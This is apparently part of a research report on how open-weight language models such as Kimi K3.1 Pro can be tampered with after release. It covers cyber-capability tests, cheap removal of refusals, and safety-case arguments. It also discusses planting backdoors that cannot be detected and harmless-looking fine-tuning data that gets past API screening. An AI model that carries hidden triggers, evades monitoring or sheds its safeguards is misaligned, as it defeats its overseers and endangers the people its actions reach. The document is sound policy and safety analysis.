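Kimi K3.1 Pro started from Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more post-training, the later stages that turn a model trained on general text into a capable assistant or agent. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro on its own services from October 23, 2026, and published the weights on November 4.

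*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as post-training grew, although nobody had set out to train it for hacking. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. For the open-weight release, it removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

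Moonshot then ran an in-house test on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has to make the program run code of the model's choosing. It has three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
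|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without removing the data | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

Comparing versions of the same model trained with and without the removed data is good practice, and few companies publish such comparisons. But removing the data had only a small effect. The version trained on all the data gained 57.2 points over K3, and the removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. Programming and hacking use much of the same knowledge, so a model can learn a lot about exploiting software from data that contains no attacks. Casper and colleagues left open whether data filtering can work for computer security. This comparison is evidence that filtering leaves most of the skill in place, at least when applied this late in training.

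AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot's stated aim is to avoid publishing open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability." Moonshot did not promise a harmless model. According to Maier, Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro is still behind proprietary models that have been public for at least three months.

### The missing fine-tuning test

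Published accounts of the launch describe no test of whether fine-tuning restores the lost skill. It probably could. Moonshot removed data from the later stages of training, so whatever K3 had learned about security before then may still be in the weights. Data for fine-tuning is also easier to find than in biology, because software companies and researchers routinely publish details of flaws after fixing them.

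The model's size is an obstacle for attackers. At 4 bits per weight, its 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes, more than twice the memory of a server with eight 80-gigabyte graphics processors, and training requires considerably more. An amateur therefore couldn't train it at home, but a state or a well-funded criminal group could rent the hardware.

Moonshot was unusually well placed to measure this because it had both the removed security tasks and a version of the model trained with them. It could have trained the release version on those tasks and reported how much computation it took to reach 90.5%. That figure would have shown whether the removal delays an attacker by hours or by months.

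K3.1 Pro, however, already gives cause for concern without any modification, since it solves 81% of the tasks as shipped. Evaluators learn the most from fine-tuning tests when the released model looks safe, as gpt-oss did on the biology questions it refused. For K3.1 Pro, such a test would show how effective the precaution is, but a good result would not mean that the model is weak at hacking.

Since the weights came out, the UK AI Security Institute has tested K3.1 Pro on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must break into and move through step by step. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June 2026, on three new ranges. It was the first open-weight model to do so, though neither model completed the hardest range. Anthropic has released stronger models since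 June, so the result supports Moonshot's claim that its model trails the closed frontier by some months. The result does not resolve the question about fine-tuning, and no published test appears to have resolved it yet.

### What other developers report

OpenAI's study was unusual for its time. Casper and colleagues identified the ten organizations with the most downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, as of October 2025, and read the documentation for each one's most downloaded language model released that year. Six of the ten mentioned filtering or selecting training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. Only gpt-oss came with any report of tampering tests. None of the documents mentioned training for tamper resistance, releasing the model in stages or tracking modified copies. Casper and colleagues also found no tampering tests for well-known image and video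 generators that people use for deepfakes.

They stress that a missing report doesn't prove that a company did no testing. But a government or customer deciding whether to trust a model can't rely on tests that nobody has described. Some developers published very little about any kind of safety. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) notes that DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for its R1 model.

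The record for 2026 is better in some respects. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published in July before Moonshot released K3's weights, describes a joint test by the British institute and its American counterpart. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. That put it ahead of GLM-5.2, which NIST considered the strongest open-weight model for hacking as of June. TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack* gives GLM-5.2's score as 24%. It also reports that K3 never achieved full control in 41 tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the best comparison models averaged 20 of 41. The agencies also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

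*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested a competitor's open-weight model, GLM-5.3, in September. The model produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate set of tests, after Anthropic had removed the model's safeguards, it complied with every harmful request.

Outsiders have thus begun to test more, and Moonshot published a useful comparison, but neither is the same as a developer attacking its own model before release, as OpenAI did. Openness about training data has not improved much either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none fully documented its data. These examples don't replace a new survey like the one by Casper and colleagues, and some companies may have run unpublished tests.

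### Larger models have more to hide

Testing a modified model does not always take a million dollars. Dombrowski and colleagues, at the research organization FAR.AI, published software that removes a model's refusals and compares the model before and after. They call the difference the safety gap, and estimate it from:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on WMDP-Bio × share of harmful requests answered

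Multiplying the two makes sense because a model is of little use to an attacker if it refuses everything or answers everything wrongly. The safety gap is this product after safeguards are removed minus the product before.

They applied this to ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights. One method fine-tuned the models on only 51 harmful requests with answers, and another edited the weights without training. The gap grew with model size because larger models have more knowledge for refusals to withhold.

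Suppose, for example, that removing safeguards raises the share of harmful requests answered from 10% to 90%. For a small model with 40% accuracy, the product of share answered and accuracy rises from 0.04 to 0.36, a gap of 0.32. For a large model with 75% accuracy, it rises from 0.075 to 0.675, a gap of 0.6. The refusals were equally weak in both models, but removing them raises the product almost twice as much in the large one.

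The numbers are only a rough guide to danger. A model that knows no biology but answers everything would score 0.25 by guessing. The measure also treats knowledge and willingness as independent, so it doesn't show whether the model gives correct answers to the particular requests it had refused. It mainly reflects the loss of refusals, whereas OpenAI's study also tried to add new skills.

Even so, the trend is a reason not to rely on refusal rates as models grow. If two generations of a model both refuse 99% of harmful requests, their reports will look the same, but the newer model may be far more dangerous once someone removes its refusals. The tools for checking this lag behind the largest models. On one server with eight processors, the toolkit could modify models of up to about 300 billion weights, roughly a tenth the size of K3.1 Pro.

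Removing refusals is also common in practice. Stokel-Walker, writing in *Transformer*, a publication about AI, reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. The count includes many versions of the same models, and doesn't show how many people use them or for what. By November 11, a week after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1, one user was advertising an "unrestricted" version. The developer of a popular tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that the result is simply a model that answers questions. Hugging Face took down one model that its maker had explicitly marketed for attacks, but others with similar descriptions stayed up.

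### Benefits and added risk

Much of what researchers know about tampering comes from open-weight models. Che and colleagues could fine-tune and prune 65 versions of Llama because Meta had published its weights, and Rosati and colleagues could find the weaknesses of SpecDef because others had released models to test it on. Outsiders can do only a small part of this work through a company's interface.

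Publishing weights also spreads control over AI beyond a few companies. Mozilla cites a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language and an app that diagnoses diseased cassava plants on East African farmers' phones, even without a signal. Organizations with private data can run a model on their own machines. Moonshot argues that open models help security by letting more people check their own software, including old code that gets little attention. Casper and colleagues expect a good future to involve both open and closed models, and warn that keeping some models closed could concentrate power or hold back science.

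The argument from marginal risk is that a release adds little danger if similar models are already available. We can write this as:

marginal risk = R(new model, B) − the largest R(old model, B) among the models already available

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss to estimate the first term, but they tested the older open-weight models without fine-tuning them. This probably understated what the older models could do and so overstated the added risk. This cautious choice makes their conclusion that the release added little risk in biology more convincing.

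The evidence on whether releasing K3.1 Pro added risk is mixed. DeepSeek's open-weight model scored 4.7 points higher on Moonshot's own test, which suggests that the release added no risk. But in AISI's tests, K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to perform at the level of Mythos 5. Writing one attack and carrying out a long intrusion are different skills, and K3.1 Pro may add risk only in the second. Moonshot's comparison with closed models is less relevant, because a closed model's provider can block suspicious requests and ban users. A criminal may therefore gain a lot from an open-weight model even if it is weaker than the best closed one.

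Small increases in capability can also add up. If ten releases each score three points higher than the last, every developer can truthfully say that its model added little, even though open models have gained 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say that developers should also consider absolute risk. OpenAI's High threshold sets an absolute limit, whereas Moonshot's stated aim is relative to a frontier that keeps moving. A company could meet that aim and still release ever more capable hacking models, as long as each stayed a few months behind the best closed ones.

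Open-weight models have improved quickly. In OpenAI's August 2025 tests, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could get through a simulated network without hints. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025 every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, a test of long attacks. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 could keep track of a long attack and recover from failed approaches more reliably than earlier open-weight models, and its successor matched Mythos 5. AISI estimates that open-weight models are about 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Defenders can use that time to prepare, but it is short for a hospital or town council that takes a year to replace its software.

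### Releases that nobody can take back

OpenAI could return to an earlier version of GPT-4o when an update went wrong, but it can't replace the copies of gpt-oss that people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues found that people were downloading gpt-oss over three million times a month. Those copies would keep working even if OpenAI discovered a serious problem today.

A release decision therefore has to account for future attacks as well as present ones. Better training methods, cheaper computing or a newly published dataset can let an attacker get more out of a model for the same money, so R(θ, B) can rise even if the weights never change. Casper and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on a few examples and letting a model reason for longer raised its performance well above what its developer had advertised. OpenAI's million-dollar attack used mid-2025 methods and could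 have missed capabilities that a better method would later bring out of the same weights.

Newer models partly offset this problem. Hardly anyone who wants help with hacking would now spend a million dollars on improving gpt-oss when K3.1 Pro is free to download and far more capable. Later improvements in tools matter most for a model that is still among the best available, or that can do something its successors can't. If developers of newer models filter their training data more strictly, an older, unfiltered model could remain the better choice for an attacker for years. The offset is also little reassurance about overall risk, since it exists only because attackers can now get stronger models.

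Developers can't undo a release, so outside testing should happen before they publish the weights. A company can allow time for this by first offering the model on its own servers, as the two governments' test of K3 showed. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights only twelve days after launching the model. AISI's results appeared nearly five weeks after that, too late for Moonshot to respond by keeping the model closed.

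## Safety cases for models that others can modify

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, an internal group had to judge whether the test results were good enough. A safety case puts the reasoning behind such a judgment in writing. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, which began using it formally in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety policies.

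When other people hold the weights, a developer can no longer rely on the usual arguments that the model refuses harmful requests and that filters catch whatever it doesn't refuse. The developer can still argue that the model is unable to cause serious harm, but has to show this for modified versions too.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out how a developer could argue that a model cannot add much to the risk of cyberattacks. Several of them worked at the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Their template has four kinds of part. Claims are statements about the system. Arguments explain why narrower claims together support a broader one. Evidence, such as a test result, directly supports the narrowest claims. A defeater is a reason a claim could be false despite the evidence.

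The safety case's top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, which is too broad to test. The developer breaks it down into scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one, a person with some technical background but no security training uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer claims that the model can't raise this person to the level of a junior security specialist. Since nobody can test this on a real power grid, the developer substitutes a claim about hacking exercises. This substitution requires a further claim that a model that fails the exercises would also fail at the real task.

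The evidence is the scores and records showing that the evaluators tried hard to bring out the model's abilities, including by fine-tuning. Goemans and colleagues also list defeaters, which are reasons the safety case could be wrong. A government might have a private collection of software flaws that would make better training data than the evaluators had. Evaluators under commercial pressure might pick exercises the model does badly on.

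In this template, fine-tuning is mainly a way to find out what the released model can already do. A developer can also use the same experiments to learn what an attacker could turn the model into.

### Which arguments survive publication

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments for an AI system's safety into four types, illustrated by reasons a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant (inability), in jail (control) or honest (trustworthiness), or the head of a security company may vouch that the diamond is safe (deference), as a trusted AI adviser would vouch for other AI systems. For misuse, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes two kinds of safety case, one based on inability and the other on control.

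Publishing the weights rules out most control arguments, because users can switch off external filters and Clymer and colleagues list secure weights as a precondition for such arguments. For a trustworthiness argument, the developer has to show that good behavior will last for the whole period the safety case covers. Refusal training can't ensure this when a few training examples can undo it. The strength of a deference argument depends on what the AI adviser examined, since a verdict on the released weights, like an ordinary test, doesn't cover modified versions.

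*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how much a control argument relies on the developer controlling access to the model. Its hypothetical developer offers a model only through its own service. The developer pays a team to get past the safeguards, measures how long this takes, and estimates how many would-be attackers the effort would deter. It also promises to improve the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the risk rises. In the paper's simulation, someone publishes a prompting trick that defeats every safeguard, and the risk takes three months to cross the acceptable limit, so the developer has time to react. If the weights were public, it could do very little in that time.

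Filters can still support the safety case, but it can't depend on them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends releasing filters with open-weight models because they help prevent accidents and misuse by unsophisticated people.

Inability is the safety argument best suited to open-weight models. Clymer and colleagues' 2024 version requires that the model be too weak to cause a catastrophe even if its developer published it without restrictions. One step is the claim that the model will remain incapable as people modify it. A developer that controls the weights can support this claim by monitoring the model's abilities after release. Without that control, it needs a margin of safety, which it can measure by testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task. If the model fails even these, a modest improvement is unlikely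 to make it dangerous.

Fewer models will pass as capabilities grow. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to their 2025 releases because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. An argument that a model lacks particular knowledge might hold for longer. Clymer and colleagues note that an AI system is unlikely to carry out certain plans without particular facts, however capable it otherwise is. They suggest that developers keep checking whether a model has relearned such facts and reset it if it has. A developer cannot reset other people's copies of a published model, so it has to show in advance that relearning would take substantial resources.

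### A worked case for an open-weight model

Suppose a company wants to publish a language model with 30 billion weights on February 1, 2027, and has filtered hazardous biology out of all its training data. The figures are hypothetical, but the example shows what a complete safety case would contain.

The main claim is that until August 1, 2027, nobody who starts from these weights and spends at most $50,000 can make a model that gives novices significant help with a biological weapon. In the notation used for harm within a budget, this becomes:

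R(θ, $50,000) ≤ 60%

Harm here is the score on a private test of practical biology questions.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Allowed changes | Full fine-tuning, LoRA, pruning, quantization, merging with other public models, and direct edits to weights or activations. The modified model may use a web browser. |
| Modification budget | $50,000 for computing, data and paid help |
| Harm threshold | 60%. In an earlier trial, only models above this score helped novices more than a search engine did. |
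| Tampering tests | Three teams, two of them from outside the company, spent $200,000 each. The best modified model scored 46%. |
| Training history | Filter code, data records and intermediate versions of the model, all open to an outside auditor |
| Inspection of weights | No layer has unusually large singular values, and no sign of deliberate rescaling turned up. |
| Safety margin | Four times the claimed budget, and 14 points below the threshold |
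| Lapse date | August 1, 2027, or earlier if a listed event occurs |

The budget is set at what a small group with some savings could spend, and the company makes no claim about states. The budget includes data and labor as well as computing, because computing may be a minor part of the cost.

The 60% threshold connects a test score to real harm, so it needs its own argument. The main defeater of that argument is that volunteers in a trial may not try as hard as someone with a real motive, a limitation that Goemans and colleagues also raise. If determined novices could benefit from a model that scores 50%, the company has set the threshold too high.

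Che and colleagues recommend that AI safety cases follow the engineering practice of testing a system beyond the load it will have to bear. The company does this by paying for attacks of $200,000 when it expects attacks of up to $50,000. A factor of two in this fourfold margin covers falling costs. If better methods and cheaper computing halve the price of an attack every six months, $50,000 in August will buy what $100,000 buys in February. The other factor of two covers attackers who spend their money more effectively than the testers did.

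Results at smaller budgets help the company judge the margin. Suppose the best scores were 38% at $12,500, 42% at $50,000 and 46% at $200,000, or two points for each doubling. At that rate, reaching 60% would take seven more doublings, to a budget of $25.6 million. If the scores had been 30%, 42% and 54%, the model would still have passed, but one more doubling would bring the score to the 60% threshold. The company shouldn't rely heavily on the extrapolation, because a better dataset could make the score jump, but a steep curve is still a good reason not to publish.

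The attacks failed partly because of how the model was trained. An attacker has to teach it the material and can't just uncover it. Feakins and colleagues criticize AI developers for building safety cases around tests of the finished system. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they don't crash in tests. Filtering training data is a decision of this kind. The UK AI Security Institute considers the two most important measures for open-weight models to be careful selection of training data and audits that give outsiders full access.

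But an audit of the data has limits. If an auditor reads 3,000 randomly chosen documents and finds nothing hazardous, then with 95% confidence at most about 0.1% of the documents are hazardous. In a collection of 400 million, as many as 400,000 could still be hazardous. The auditor will learn more from documents that the filter almost removed. The auditor should also check that the company started from random weights and did not train on the outputs of a model with hazardous knowledge.

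Inspecting the weights guards against a misleading test result. A method such as SpecDef can make ordinary fine-tuning fail while remaining easy to bypass for someone who knows how. If the inspectors find very large singular values, the teams have to undo the rescaling and repeat their attacks. However, inspection can't establish that the knowledge is absent. Clymer and colleagues warn that tools for interpreting a model's internals may miss things because their resolution is too low.

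The company also lists events that would end the safety case early, such as the publication of a hazardous dataset or a much cheaper training method. The release of a stronger open-weight model would also end it, because attackers could use that model to write training material for this one. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones at hacking. The gap may be different in biology, but six months is long enough for the situation to change.

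On August 1 the company has to repeat the tests with current methods or stop making the claim. If the model fails, the company can end downloads and offer a safer replacement, but this would only slow the old model's spread. Feakins and colleagues write that a safety case should follow a system from development until its owner takes it out of service. Nobody can do that for a published model, so before release the company also needs an argument about what will happen after August. That argument is the weakest part of the case because it uses six months of evidence to support a permanent decision.

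### Budgets and the price of tampering

A safety claim about weights can set a lower bound on the cost of making a model harmful. Let c(θ, h) be the cost of the cheapest attack that takes a model with weights θ past the harm threshold h. Anyone can make any model harmful with enough training, so c is finite for every model. The hypothetical company's claim that c is above $50,000 can still be true or false, and if it is true, nobody with less money than that can afford the attack.

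The low cost of measured attacks is a harder problem. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, undermined a model's safety training. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes a test of the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 in which an expert lowered refusals from 100% to 5% with under $500 of computing and about ten hours of work. Restoring knowledge generally takes more training than removing refusals, but it is still cheap.

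Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps cost only tens of dollars, so a developer who reports resistance to 5,000 steps may be describing an attack that costs no more than that. Even at $200 for 10,000 steps, the estimate for a model with about 7 billion weights, $50,000 would buy 2.5 million steps. A 30-billion-weight model would cost more per step, but computing would still hardly limit the attacker. Finding good data and knowing how to use it would be the main limit, if anything is. The company should therefore estimate the cost of data and skill separately and give its reasons.

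A developer can also cheat by setting the budget so low that almost any model would pass. It should base the budget on what plausible attackers can spend, and set it before seeing the test results. If the model then fails, the developer has no inability case for open release.

### Attacks that nobody tried

Tampering tests have the same coverage gap as behavioral evaluations, but for attacks instead of prompts, because a team can try only some of the enormous number of possible datasets, learning rates and methods. Casper and colleagues say that exhaustive testing would take too much computation and that nobody yet knows which attacks are necessary to test and which are redundant.

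Some attacks are probably redundant. When Che and colleagues compared how well 11 attacks worked on their unlearned models, three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation. Models that resisted one attack tended to resist similar ones. The most important pattern separated two kinds of fine-tuning on biology text from all the other attacks, so a tester who left out fine-tuning would have missed the main difference. A few varied attacks can provide much of the information from a larger set. But the patterns come from attacks that researchers already knew, applied to versions of one Llama model, and a new kind of attack may not fit them.

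The comparison with bridges is weaker here because a bridge that holds a 40-ton truck will also hold a 10-ton truck, while a model that withstands a $200,000 attack may fail against a $20 attack of another kind. In OpenAI's expensive test of gpt-oss, cheap changes produced most of the gain in biology. Spending four times the expected budget on one method therefore doesn't replace trying many methods.

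Adding more test teams doesn't solve the problem by itself either. If 20 teams chosen at random from everyone who might attack the model all fail, we can rule out a success rate above 14% with 95% confidence. After 300 failures the limit is 1%, but ten of 1,000 attackers could still succeed. For a published model, one success is enough, because that attacker can share the result. Clymer and colleagues' 2025 case requires testers who are more competent on average than the expected attackers and well paid for success. These requirements help more than adding teams of the same quality.

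Clymer and colleagues' 2024 framework also proposes that independent experts write a *risk case*, an argument that the system is dangerous, for regulators to read alongside the developer's case. Feakins and colleagues object that safety authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have reviewed and rejected the idea, and that its inventors meant it to replace safety cases, not accompany them. The proposal still seems useful for open weights, because someone paid to prove the developer wrong has a reason to look for the $20 attack.

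The worked case also draws on the training history, which is evidence that doesn't depend on sampling attacks. An undiscovered way to extract knowledge is a much smaller worry for a filtered model than for an unlearned one, where a tester has little more than failed attacks to rely on.

### Flaws that inspection cannot find

Inspecting a model's weights, without attacking the model, cannot always rule out a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that lets someone with a secret key change the model's output by slightly altering the input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for two kinds of simple network, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient method can detect, even with full access to the weights and training data. The proofs rely on the assumption, common in cryptography, that certain mathematical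 problems are too hard to solve in practice.

A separate result shows that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody without the key can feasibly find, by testing outputs, even one input on which the backdoored version differs from the original. This kind of backdoor can also survive further training, so a customer can't count on fine-tuning to remove it.

These results rule out certifying by inspection alone that a model has no planted flaws, but they don't show that every flaw is undetectable. The full-access result covers particular training methods, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether it extends to other popular ones. It also concerns deliberate sabotage, whereas leftover biology knowledge in an honestly trained model isn't hidden by cryptography.

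Kaneko (2026) shows in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only corrupt the labels of training examples, and not the weights or the random choices made in training, cannot plant a backdoor that is both effective and impossible to reconstruct. If training on those examples teaches the model when to activate the backdoor, a defender with as many labeled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. The defender still has to obtain examples that trigger the backdoor, and the proof doesn't apply to a developer who controls the whole training process.

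Other defenses don't require finding the backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that for some tasks a user can weaken or remove it anyway. The 2022 paper also suggests checking the training itself, with a cryptographic proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure and did not choose the random numbers. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training alone. In the worked case, an auditor who trusts the company can accept its training records, but one who suspects sabotage would need this kind of proof, even if tests and inspection found nothing.

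### Fine-tuning services and stolen weights

A company that keeps its weights private can use control arguments that aren't available for open models. If it sells fine-tuning, customers can make only the changes its service permits. The company can limit the number of training runs, screen customers' data, test each new model and shut down the bad ones.

Screening the training data is not enough. In *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed that attackers could use harmless-looking data to introduce harmful behavior without being caught by the detection systems of OpenAI's fine-tuning service. A safety case for such a service should therefore also include tests of the finished models and monitoring of their use. Because the company can withdraw a customer's model, it can accept some mistakes that would be permanent in an open release.

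Theft turns a closed model into an open one without the developer's consent. A simple way to include it is:

total risk ≤ chance of theft × chance of catastrophe after theft + risk from the company's own service

Clymer and colleagues' 2024 framework gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe during the deployment window. If the chance of theft in that period is 2%, and a thief would cause a catastrophe one time in ten, theft alone contributes 0.2%, so the safety case fails even if the company's own service is perfectly safe. The company can improve its security or make the stolen weights less useful by filtering the training data. To estimate the benefit of filtering, it needs the same tampering tests as an open-weight developer, with a budget that matches what whoever could steal the weights would have, usually far more than $50,000.

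Organizations that build on someone else's model also need some of this information. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that customers would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, which they could use in a safety case for their own product, but that leading developers don't currently make one available. A hospital that wants to fine-tune a model on its records could use the developer's safety case to check whether the developer's tests covered that kind of change or whether the hospital has to run its own.

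## Rules for models that change after approval in the EU and the US

Regulators have to decide for everyone when a changed product needs a new approval, whereas a developer who writes a safety case can choose when it lapses. The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment of some AI systems after an important, unplanned change, and a separate rule for general-purpose models depends on how much computation a modification takes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get certain changes approved before making them.

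### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

The AI Act distinguishes models from the systems that companies build around them. Its approval rules apply to *high-risk* systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider (the company responsible for it under the Act) must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

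Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with its current user. According to the definition in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act, a change is a substantial modification only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose.

The Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning in use, which would otherwise need constant reassessment. Under *Recital 128*, changes to such a system do not require a new assessment if the provider determined them in advance and the first assessment covered them. For example, a company could declare that its hiring software will adjust its rankings as new applications arrive. If the company later sold the software for deciding whom to dismiss, that new purpose would require a new assessment.

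According to Recital 84, a customer who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then requires the original provider to give the new one technical documentation, a description of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

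The Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems sold before those dates have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. A company that launches hiring software in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it without an assessment as long as it doesn't change the design significantly, which gives it a reason to put off even safety improvements.

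It is also unclear how much fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification. The Commission's AI Office was still working on guidelines in June 2026, when the Brussels think tank CERRE published *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*.

### The one-third threshold for general-purpose models

General-purpose models such as gpt-oss come under separate rules, which have applied since August 2025. Providers have to document each model and publish a summary of its training data. If a model has *systemic risk*, its provider also has to evaluate it and reduce its risks. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the usual measure of training compute.

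The Act does not specify when someone who modifies such a model becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier cannot find or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other.

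The Commission gives several reasons for this choice. Compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that companies can estimate fairly easily. A relative threshold treats large and small models alike, because training on the same extra data takes more compute for a larger model. The Commission also expects a modification of this size to involve a lot of new data, which makes the duties on copyright and data summaries relevant. It expects such a modification to change systemic risk in ways the original provider could not reasonably foresee.

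Another aim was to spare small companies. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson said that many European businesses modify existing models and should not be unduly burdened for small changes. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold, which it describes as mainly forward-looking.

### Five hundred steps against the threshold

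A common estimate of training compute is:

C ≈ 6 · N · D

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. Fine-tuning all of a model's weights leaves N unchanged, so the ratio of the modification's compute to the original compute equals the number of new tokens divided by the number of original tokens.

Training a hypothetical model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold would be one third of that, 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning the model for 500 steps, with 64 texts of 512 tokens in each step, would use 16.4 million tokens.

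| Modification | Training compute | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding the weights to 4 bits | None | 0% |
| Fine-tuning for 500 steps | 3.9 × 10^19 FLOP | 0.0003% |
| Fine-tuning for 10,000 steps | 7.9 × 10^20 FLOP | 0.007% |
| Further training on 6 trillion tokens of harmless text | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 120% |

The 500-step run would have to be about 300,000 times longer to reach the threshold. In the experiments described earlier, runs far below the threshold restored hazardous knowledge or removed refusals. The harmless training in the last row would make its developer a provider, although it might not make the model more dangerous.

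The numbers for a real model are similar. The longest fine-tuning attack by O'Brien and colleagues used about a six-hundredth of the threshold, and a small part of that attack was enough to undo circuit breaking. The same amount of compute can therefore have very different effects depending on the data and what the weights already contain.

The measure also has a weakness when someone merges models. The Commission counts the compute used to train existing weights toward the cumulative total of a model that combines them. If the same rule applies to modifications, averaging two public models of equal size would exceed the threshold, even though averaging takes almost no computation.

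The Commission could instead have compared the behavior of the original and modified models. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, discusses comparing their capabilities or individual answers, as well as indirect measures such as compute and data. A direct comparison would catch a loss of refusals after 500 training steps, but it could miss misbehavior that appears only with unusual prompts. Every small company that modified a model would also have to run the tests to learn whether it had become a provider.

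Lowering the compute threshold would not help much either. A threshold low enough to catch 500 steps would make providers of thousands of ordinary customers, and someone removing safeguards to commit a crime would be unlikely to report it to the AI Office. The threshold is reasonable for deciding who must keep documents, but modifications below it are not necessarily safe.

The guidelines leave some room to treat a small but dangerous modification differently, because the criterion is only indicative and the underlying test includes systemic risk. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers specifically when they exceed the one-third threshold. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

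The 10^25 figure may also change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon exceed it and that the Commission had not committed to an update. Raising the figure would also raise the fallback threshold that applies when someone modifies a model with systemic risk and that model's training compute is unknown.

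### Duties that stay with the original developer

If a modification falls below the threshold, the modified model has no new provider. The Commission argues that very large modifications are unforeseeable, which suggests that the original provider should consider smaller ones in its own risk assessment. That would put the duty on the party best able to test for them before release.

The European Commission treats a provider's own later changes to a model, including quantization and merging, as part of the same model. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must keep assessing it throughout its life. When a company offers fine-tuning as a service, the Commission decides case by case whether the company or its customer is the modifier, and an important factor is who controls the weights.

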